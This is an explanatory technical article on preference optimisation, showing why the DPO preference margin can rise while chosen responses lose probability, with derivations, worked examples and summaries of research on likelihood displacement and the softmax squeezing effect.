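# Diagnostics for preference optimisation beyond the preference margin

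## What does a preference margin measure, and what does it leave open?

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, has people or another model label the better response in each pair, and then adjusts the language model to favour responses of the preferred kind. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and a round of imitation, in which the model learns from examples how to answer requests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

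People who run preference optimisation usually judge its progress by the preference margin, which measures how much more likely the preferred response has become relative to the rejected one since training began. Because the margin is a difference between two changes, it doesn't show how much the likelihood of either response changed, or what happened to the likelihood of anything else the model might write. The margin can therefore rise steadily while the model gets worse at producing good answers. Other measurements can track the changes that the margin leaves out.

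### From token probabilities to preference pairs

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come first, then to every token that could come second given the first, and so on to the end of the response. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these steps:

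$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi$ stands for "policy", the field's word for a model viewed as a rule for producing outputs. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if some responses lose probability, others must gain it.

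Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so people use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is a sum over tokens. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a log-probability of about −139. An increase of one log unit multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and an increase of ten multiplies it by about 22,000. Large changes are easy to reach in long responses, because a shift of 0.05 log units per token, hardly noticeable at any single token, adds up to ten over 200 tokens.

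Before preference optimisation, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure later changes in log-probability against it. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues build a reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the preference data. Each item in that data is a triplet $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a chosen response ($w$ for winning) and a rejected response ($l$ for losing).

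### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model, a network that scores responses, to the preference data. It then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. The best possible policy for this problem has a closed form, which is simplest in logarithms:

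$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$$

The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which makes it expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

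The troublesome term now depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that a rater prefers one response to another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the subtraction removes $Z(x)$, and what remains is a loss that needs only four log-probabilities per pair:

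$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets.

The quantity $h_\theta(y)$ is the response's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio is the response's **implicit reward**, so called because DPO uses it in place of a separate reward model. The **preference margin** is the expression in the inner square brackets, the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. **Preference accuracy** is the share of pairs whose margin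 is positive.

When training starts, the trained model and the reference are normally identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The loss falls as the margin rises, but no finite margin brings it to zero. Each gradient step pushes toward a higher chosen log-probability and a lower rejected one, weighting a pair with margin $m$ by $\sigma(-\beta m)$. That weight is 0.5 at the start. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is still about 0.2 at a margin of 14 log units and drops to 0.05 only at around 30.

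### Raw gap, margin and logged margin

Three different numbers pass for "the margin" in conversation. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, regroups the four log-probabilities in a way that separates two of them:

$$m=\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the raw log-probability gap, and its sign shows which of the two responses the trained model is more likely to write. The second bracket is the same gap in the reference model. The margin is the change in the gap due to training, so it can differ in sign from the raw gap. For example, the reference model might put the rejected response 30 log units above the chosen one, which can easily happen when the rejected response is much shorter. If training then produces a margin of 20, the pair counts as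 a success in preference accuracy, although the trained model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often the raw gap favours the chosen response, which they call ranking accuracy. On the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following comparisons, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after a correction for length. Length explains part of the poor score, since chosen responses tend to be longer and longer texts have lower probabilities. The rest follows largely from the loss. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 log units, the margin has to exceed 30 before the ranking flips. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss on that pair has by then fallen below 0.05 and its gradient weight to a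 tenth of the starting value. The models in the comparison are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any DPO run. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical of the two measures because users sample from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference.

The third number, which training logs usually show, is the margin multiplied by $\beta$. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) report a margin of 14.45 log units for standard DPO on Pythia-410M, a small open model. This means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown nearly two-million-fold. At $\beta=0.1$, a training log would show this margin as 1.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the best value of $\beta$ depends on the model and the data, so it often differs between runs. Two logged margins are therefore comparable only after dividing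 each by its own $\beta$.

### What a training library logs

TRL is a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, and its maintainer documents the logged quantities in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. The trainer sets $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and, if the user supplies no reference model, takes the model as it stood before DPO began. Without any extra configuration it records the following:

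| Name in the log | Content |
|---|---|
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | average log-probability of the chosen and of the rejected responses |
| `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected` | average implicit reward of each, with $\beta$ included |
| `rewards/margins` | average margin, multiplied by $\beta$ |
| `rewards/accuracies` | preference accuracy |

The raw gap and the unscaled margin are not logged separately, but a user can get the raw gap by subtracting the two `logps` entries and the unscaled margin by dividing `rewards/margins` by $\beta$. The documentation describes `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability given "to the tokens in the chosen completion", which could mean either a sum over each response or a mean per token. A user can check which it is on a fixed evaluation set by multiplying the change in `logps/chosen` since the first step by $\beta$. If the figures are sums,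 the result should equal `rewards/chosen`.

TRL also logs metrics other than the margin, including the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how widely they spread. But it computes entropy on the dataset's text, and a change in entropy does not show which outputs gained or lost probability. None of the default metrics covers responses from outside the preference pairs.

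Other libraries differ. Thinking Machines, an AI company, lists the loss, accuracy, margin, chosen reward and rejected reward as the key metrics in the DPO guide for its Tinker training service. The guide's sample log shows why the scale of a logged margin needs checking. The chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021. An extra multiplication by $\beta = 0.1$ would explain the factor of ten. The logged loss of 0.684 fits the larger figure, because an average scaled margin of 0.0021 cannot bring the average loss below 0.692.

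### Two policies with the same margin

Adding a constant $c$ to both log-ratios in a pair, $a$ and $b$, does not change the loss, because the margin $(a+c)-(b+c)$ still equals $a-b$. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. The gradient weight depends on the same difference, so once the margin is large, training on the loss does little to raise the chosen response's probability again, however low it has fallen.

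An example with four possible outputs makes the size of the gap plain.

| Output | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.018 |
| Rejected response | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Another good answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated text | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Under policy A the chosen response has a log-ratio of $\ln(0.54/0.30)$, or 0.59, and the rejected response has $\ln(0.06/0.30)$, or −1.61. Under policy B both log-ratios are lower by $\ln 30$, at −2.81 and −5.01, so the margin is still $\ln 9$, about 2.2. At $\beta=0.1$ both policies have a loss of 0.589, a logged margin of 0.22 and a preference accuracy of 100%. Yet policy A gives one of the two good answers 84% of the time, while policy B produces unrelated text 95% of the time.

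The example shows that nothing in the DPO loss ranks policy A above policy B, not that DPO would turn this reference model into B. Real runs do move towards B to varying degrees, in that the chosen response often loses probability while the loss improves (likelihood displacement).

The two policies differ in `rewards/chosen`, which is +0.06 for A and −0.28 for B. But suppose policy B's last two entries were swapped, so that it put 0.95 on the other good answer and 0.03 on unrelated text. That model would be excellent, yet every number computed from the pair, including both absolute log-probabilities, would be the same. Measurements on the pair can show that probability has left it but not where it went, so a fuller set of diagnostics includes measurements on other text.

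*Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes the related objection that accuracy on fixed datasets does not account for how likely the tested pairs are under the model. In policy B the pair has 2% of the probability, so an accuracy of 100% there describes a choice between two responses that the model almost never writes.

The derivation of DPO deliberately uses this cancellation to remove $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. For a given prompt, this difference is harmless because it adds the same constant to the reward of every response. A policy cannot add a constant to the log-ratio of every response, because its probabilities would no longer sum to one, but it can shift the log-ratios of both responses in a pair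 by the same amount and offset the change across the other responses. Preference data cover so few of the possible responses that there is nearly always room to do this.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to this limited coverage. They split the DPO loss into a term that carries the preference labels and a regulariser that needs no labels and keeps the policy close to the reference. Standard DPO computes the regulariser on the labelled pairs alone. Computing it over all responses would also determine the absolute likelihoods, provided an optimum exists. Nobody can enumerate all responses, so their method groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response" and uses its total probability.

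### What the margin establishes

The margin is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. Policy A and policy B would each pick the chosen response nine times in ten if limited to the two responses in the example, whereas the reference model would pick it half the time. This measure could be enough for someone who wants to use the trained model only to rank answers written by other systems.

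There is also a guarantee for fresh pairs. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a standard result on logistic losses to DPO:

$$P^*-P\le\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*}$$

$P$ is how accurately the sign of the margin predicts raters' preferences over the whole population of pairs, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss over the same population, and the starred quantities are the best values any predictor could reach. So if the loss is close to its optimum, the accuracy must be close to its optimum too. The bound is loose, though, because an excess loss of 0.01 still allows the accuracy to be 14 percentage points below its optimum.

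Even a model with unlimited capacity may be unable to reach the starred values, because its margins must be consistent with one another. For any three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no policy can make all three margins positive. Preference accuracy may therefore stall below 100% because of the raters' preferences rather than the training.

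Wills and colleagues note that both responses may lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction, and they do not treat accuracy alone as evidence that generated responses have improved. A positive average margin on held-out pairs is good evidence that, on pairs like those, the model separates chosen from rejected responses more than the reference model did.

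## How can the margin grow while the chosen response becomes less likely?

The margin grows whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the chosen one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They also use it for a single pair whose chosen response has become less likely. The two uses can give different results, because the average may rise while many individual chosen responses become less likely.

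Displacement can happen even though half of every DPO update pushes up the probability of the chosen response, because all of the model's probabilities depend on the same parameters. The push down on the rejected response therefore changes the probability of the chosen one as well.

### What one update does to a pair

Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_l$ for the gradient of the rejected one's. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w$ and against $g_l$:

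$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $m$ the margin. If the step is small, the log-probability of any response changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, applied this to both members of the pair:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$
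$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. Because it appears in both lines, the change in each response's likelihood depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this **gradient entanglement**. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. So, to a first approximation, a DPO step on a pair never shrinks that pair's margin, regardless of whether each response becomes more or less likely.

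Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The inner product is then 1.6. With $C$ set to 1, the two halves of the update have these effects:

| Part of the update | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push up on the chosen response | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Push down on the rejected response | −1.6 | −4.0 | +2.4 |
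| Both together | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |

The upward push raises the rejected response by more than the chosen one, so it shrinks the margin. All of the margin's growth comes from the downward push, which also makes the chosen response less likely.

The factor $C$ multiplies both changes, so $\beta$ and the learning rate don't affect the sign of either change at a given point in training. Halving the learning rate because `logps/chosen` is falling should therefore only slow the fall.

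Both responses can also become more likely, which happens when the inner product exceeds $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. Both become less likely when it exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that both log-probabilities trended upward with Mistral 7B and downward with Llama-3 8B, while the margin grew in both runs. They report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes a joint fall more likely. One plausible reason is that a softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives unlikely tokens larger gradients, and SFT has often made the rejected text the less likely of the two. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement as DPO's tendency to take the probabilities of both responses to zero. This fits many runs, but the equations do not require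 it.

### The disentanglement band

DPO gives its two pushes equal weight, as do some of its variants, but many other losses do not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, cover both kinds with one pair of equations. Let $d_w$ be the weight that a loss puts on raising the chosen response and $d_l$ the weight it puts on lowering the rejected one. In the limit of very small steps, the two log-probabilities $z_w$ and $z_l$ change at these rates:

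$$\dot z_w=d_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2-d_l\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$
$$\dot z_l=d_w\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-d_l\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

Yuan and colleagues had already derived a step-by-step version for margin-based losses. The newer paper extends it to losses that score the two responses separately, and works out which weights give the desired result. Call the cosine $\rho$ and assume it is positive. The chosen response holds steady or rises if $\dot z_w\ge 0$. Substituting $\rho\lVert g_w\rVert\lVert g_l\rVert$ for the inner product and dividing by $d_l\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ turns this into a lower limit on $d_w/d_l$. The same steps applied to $\dot z_l\le 0$ give an upper limit:

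$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}$$

This range is the **disentanglement band**. Below it both responses fall, and above it both rise. In the example the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5, and DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it. Holding $d_l$ at 1 and raising $d_w$ shows what the other regions look like:

| $d_w/d_l$ | Position | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
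|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below the band | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | inside the band | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 3 | above the band | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The margin grows fastest in the row where the chosen response loses probability, so someone who compared these three settings by margin alone would pick that setting. At ratios above 4, the margin would shrink, because it is guaranteed to grow only when the weights are equal.

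The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. Its upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times its lower edge, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients. This factor is 1.56 at a cosine of 0.8 and 1.11 at 0.95. If the cosine is zero or negative, no choice of positive weights makes the chosen response less likely or the rejected one more likely.

DPO's ratio stays at 1 during training. CPO, a variant that adds an imitation term on the chosen response, has a larger $d_w$ and therefore a higher ratio. DIL-BCE, which scores the two responses separately, has $d_w=\sigma(-h_w)$ and $d_l=\sigma(h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios to the reference. Its ratio also starts at 1 but changes as the log-ratios change. Once the chosen log-ratio has fallen to −0.25 and the rejected one to −1, the ratio is about 2.1, which would be inside the example's band. This fits the observation by Chen,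 Wu and colleagues that runs may reach the desired regime only after an early phase.

Their experiments with models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters mostly agree with this account. CPO had low cosines, and therefore a wide band, but its ratio was often at or above the upper edge, and both responses became more likely. Scoring the responses separately doesn't guarantee that a loss stays in the band either, since DDRO, another loss of that type, left it on Pythia-2.8B.

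They also tested the idea with their reward calibration method, which rescales the two pushes so that $d_w/d_l$ equals $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$, the point with the same proportional distance to each edge (2 in the example). With calibration, runs more often kept the chosen response's likelihood up while the rejected one's fell. This is good evidence that the weight ratio affects the likelihoods, but the evidence that calibration produces better models is weaker. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated run looks broken. That run scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which most other losses reached about 61%, and its scores on three benchmarks match those of the uncalibrated DDRO run to two decimal places. On Qwen2.5-7B, where no run had collapsed, DPO gained half a point from calibration.

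The band describes one pair at one moment under plain gradient descent, but real training averages over many pairs and uses adaptive optimisers. The signs can also change during a run. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the chosen reward under standard DPO rose at first and fell markedly after step 1,000, so checking it only early in the run would have missed the decline.

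### Why the two gradients are similar

The chosen and rejected responses answer the same prompt and often share much of their wording. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs that differ in a single token, such as "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". At the differing token, the update raises the probability of the chosen word, as intended. The probabilities of any shared tokens before it don't change, because the upward and downward pushes on them cancel.

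The chosen response can lose probability on the tokens after the one that differs. Each of these tokens appears in both responses, so the update pushes it up in one context and down in the other, and the push is stronger where the token is less likely. If the next word has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward push on its score is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. If both pushes carry over fully between such similar contexts, the net push on the word is proportional to −0.1, even in the chosen response. The theorem assumes this carry-over and that the shared words are at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one. Under these conditions, no shared token after the difference can gain probability, and a longer shared ending means a larger loss for the chosen response.

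Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were single words, the chosen answer became more likely. When the chosen and rejected answers shared a short ending, the chosen answer became less likely, and a long shared ending reduced its likelihood further. The gradients at the words "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those at some of the shared words were almost parallel.

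In the runs with shared endings, the chosen responses became less likely even though the inner product never crossed the threshold at which the equations predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose there. The cosine and the drop in likelihood both grew with the length of the shared ending, so the cosine seems more reliable for comparing runs than as an exact test of whether the chosen response will become less likely.

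### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Shared wording can't explain a drop in the chosen response's probability when the two responses are different single tokens. Razin and colleagues tested this case with prompts from the Persona dataset, each containing a statement that the model must agree or disagree with in one token. They assigned every prompt a preferred and a dispreferred token, fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest drop in the chosen token's probability in each run.

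| Model | Preference trained | Chosen token, start → low point | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
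| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, but they are separate tokens. Razin and colleagues call a displacement benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. How far the chosen response's probability falls does not determine which kind it is. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but the notable gains went to other ways of writing the same answer. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell by only 0.21, but part of that went to "yes".

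The catastrophic cases in the table are those where the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings. Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". Razin and colleagues later found the same pattern with refusals of unsafe requests. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so nearly any displacement is harmful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects this to several earlier reports that DPO degrades mathematics and reasoning.

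### How output vectors decide which tokens gain

The theorems in *Unintentional Unalignment* explain how "Yes" can profit from a contest between "No" and "Never". A language model first turns the prompt $x$ into a vector $e_x$, its hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $u_z$, also called its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product $\langle u_z,e_x\rangle$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To favour the chosen token over the rejected one, training moves $e_x$ in the direction $u_w-u_l$. That raises the score of every token whose output vector points the same way. For any token $z$ other than the two in the pair, the rate of change is

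$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=\kappa\,\big[\langle u_z,\,u_w-u_l\rangle+c\,\big]$$

where $\kappa$ is positive and $c$ is the same for all such tokens.

Suppose output vectors have a single coordinate that records how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, their difference is +1, which points towards "Yes". Moving the hidden embedding by one unit in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Real output vectors have many more dimensions, but Razin and colleagues often found that $u_w-u_l$ had a large component at right angles to $u_w$, so that much of the update had little to do with the chosen token itself.

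The chosen token's own rate is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_w=\kappa\Big[A-(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\langle u_w,u_l\rangle-\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi_z\langle u_z,u_w-u_l\rangle\Big]$$

with $\pi_w$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_z$ for the tokens' current probabilities. $A$ is never negative and collects the squared lengths of the vectors involved. The second term pulls the chosen token down when its output vector resembles the rejected token's. The third pulls it down when other tokens, particularly likely ones, lie in the direction $u_w-u_l$. For responses of several tokens, similarity between the hidden embeddings along the two responses matters as well, and Razin and colleagues built a predictor of displacement, the CHES score, from that result.

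The formula gives the rate of change in an output's log-probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also accounts for the output's current probability. A rise of 0.1 log units takes an output from 0.5 to about 0.55, but takes one at 0.001 only to about 0.0011. Most of the lost probability therefore probably goes to outputs that the model already favoured.

All of these theorems rely on a simplification called the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden embedding of every prompt and partial response as a free parameter that training can change directly. In a real network, shared layers produce the embeddings, so changing one changes others, and the theorems leave out how the architecture shapes those changes. They also describe only the instantaneous change in a token's probability, not how far it will have fallen by the end of a run.

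With a single pair of one-token responses, displacement can occur only if the hidden embedding moves. Razin and colleagues show that if $e_x$ stays fixed and only the output vectors learn, the chosen token's rate becomes $\kappa(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\lVert e_x\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. Yuan and colleagues also froze the hidden states in their theorem on single tokens and found that the chosen token becomes more likely. The same happened in their GPT-2 experiment, but the chosen tokens became less likely in all the newer models that Razin and colleagues trained. The two experiments differ in model, task and training data, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results.

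### What the one-token runs rule out

Earlier papers had proposed other causes. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) blamed limited model capacity and interference between many training samples. Pal and colleagues (2024) pointed to pairs of long responses that differ in only a few tokens. Rafailov and colleagues, in a follow-up to the DPO paper, suspected the SFT stage.

None of these is necessary for the chosen response to become less likely. A model with eight billion parameters has ample capacity to learn one preference between two tokens, and with a single pair there are no other samples to interfere. Shared wording cannot matter in one-token responses. To test whether SFT was responsible, Razin and colleagues repeated the runs on base models without SFT and report similar results. Replacing DPO with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed margin, made no qualitative difference either.

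These factors can still make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues derive when training on a second pair lowers the probability of the first pair's chosen token. The obvious case is when one prompt's chosen token is another's rejected token, but unrelated preferences can also interfere. Suppose "Yes" is the chosen token for one prompt, and training on another prompt favours "Sure" over "Maybe". If "Sure" is already likelier than "Maybe" on the first prompt, the second pair usually lowers the probability of "Yes" there. SFT may also contribute by raising the chosen token's probability to 0.99 before DPO starts, which leaves almost no room for it to rise.

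The explanation that has held up best is that similar pairs cause displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several papers that reached this conclusion, but notes that they measured similarity differently. Pal and colleagues counted edits between the texts, while Razin and colleagues compared hidden embeddings. These findings agree less than they seem to, because two responses can be close on one measure and far apart on the other.

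### The curvature account

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, locate the problem in the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes in a given direction. They study a softmax classifier whose input features never change, and track its residual, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target. For small steps, each update multiplies the component of the residual along direction $k$ by roughly

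$$1-\eta\,\mu\,\lambda_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the curvature in that direction and $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector. For the chosen response $\eta$ is positive, so the gap shrinks, fastest where the curvature is high. They model the push against the rejected response as ordinary training with a negative $\eta$. The factor then exceeds one and the gap widens, again fastest where the curvature is high. If $|\eta|\mu$ were 0.1 and the curvature stayed constant, 20 steps would multiply a component with curvature 0.5 by about 2.7, while a component with curvature 0.05 would grow by only a tenth.

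One proposed remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters and so adds a correction that depends on curvature. For the rejected response, the shift has to go in the opposite direction from usual, or the problem gets worse. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones and kept the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely.

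The curvature analysis does not fully explain displacement. Luo and colleagues equate displacement with the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. Mouiche and Bahi separate the two, listing a joint fall in the likelihood of both responses as one failure and squeezing as another. The distinction matters because the curvature analysis covers only the downward push and holds the features fixed. Razin and colleagues proved that, with fixed features and a single pair of one-token responses, the upward push on the chosen token always at least offsets the effect of the downward push on it. In that case, the chosen token can become less likely only if the hidden embedding moves. Curvature may well govern how strongly the downward push acts, and tests on real models, whose features do move, suggest that controlling it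 helps.

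## Why do unrelated outputs lose probability, and where does it go?

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other outputs must gain probability. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that all the responses they tracked during DPO lost probability, including text unrelated to the pair, so the gain was not spread over everything else. They attribute these losses to the squeezing effect, which a softmax produces whenever training lowers the probability of one of its outputs.

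### One softmax step

Take a single choice among a few outputs, and suppose that training only pushes output $k$ down. The model gives each output $i$ a score $s_i$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The log-probability of output $k$ is then $s_k-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Its derivative is $1-p_k$ with respect to its own score and $-p_i$ with respect to the score of any other output. A step that lowers this log-probability moves each score against its derivative:

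$$\Delta s_k=-\eta\,(1-p_k),\qquad \Delta s_i=+\eta\,p_i\quad (i\neq k)$$

Ren and Sutherland derive this for a model in which training changes only the final layer. The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector entering that layer.

The second equation holds because outputs compete for probability. Output $k$ becomes less likely if its own score falls or if its competitors' scores rise. Raising a likely competitor's score takes more probability from $k$ than raising an unlikely competitor's score by the same amount, so a gradient step that lowers $k$'s probability raises each competitor's score in proportion to that competitor's current probability.

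Every competitor's score goes up, but a probability depends on how a score compares with all the others:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{\Delta s_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\Delta s_j}}$$

With four outputs and a step size of 1, the result depends heavily on which output the step pushes down:

| Output | Before | Push down D | Push down B | Push down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.887 | 0.939 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.034 | 0.198 |
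| C | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

When training pushes down D, the least likely output, B loses 42% of its probability and C loses 48%, although neither was a training target. A's probability rises by 0.087, and less than a hundredth of that increase comes from D. Pushing down A instead raises the probabilities of B, C and D.

For small steps, the change in the log-probability of an output $i$ other than $k$ simplifies to

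$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\eta\,(p_i-T),\qquad T=\sum_j p_j^2-p_k$$

An output that training does not target gains probability if its probability is above $T$ and loses if it is below. The sum of squared probabilities measures how peaked the distribution is. It is 1 if one output has all the probability and close to zero if many outputs share it evenly. In the example it is about 0.665. When training pushes down D, the threshold is 0.664, so only A gains. When training pushes down A, the threshold is −0.135, so every other output gains.

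A real update is much smaller than the one in the table, but repeated updates add up. They also reinforce each other, because each one makes the distribution more peaked and so raises the threshold for the next.

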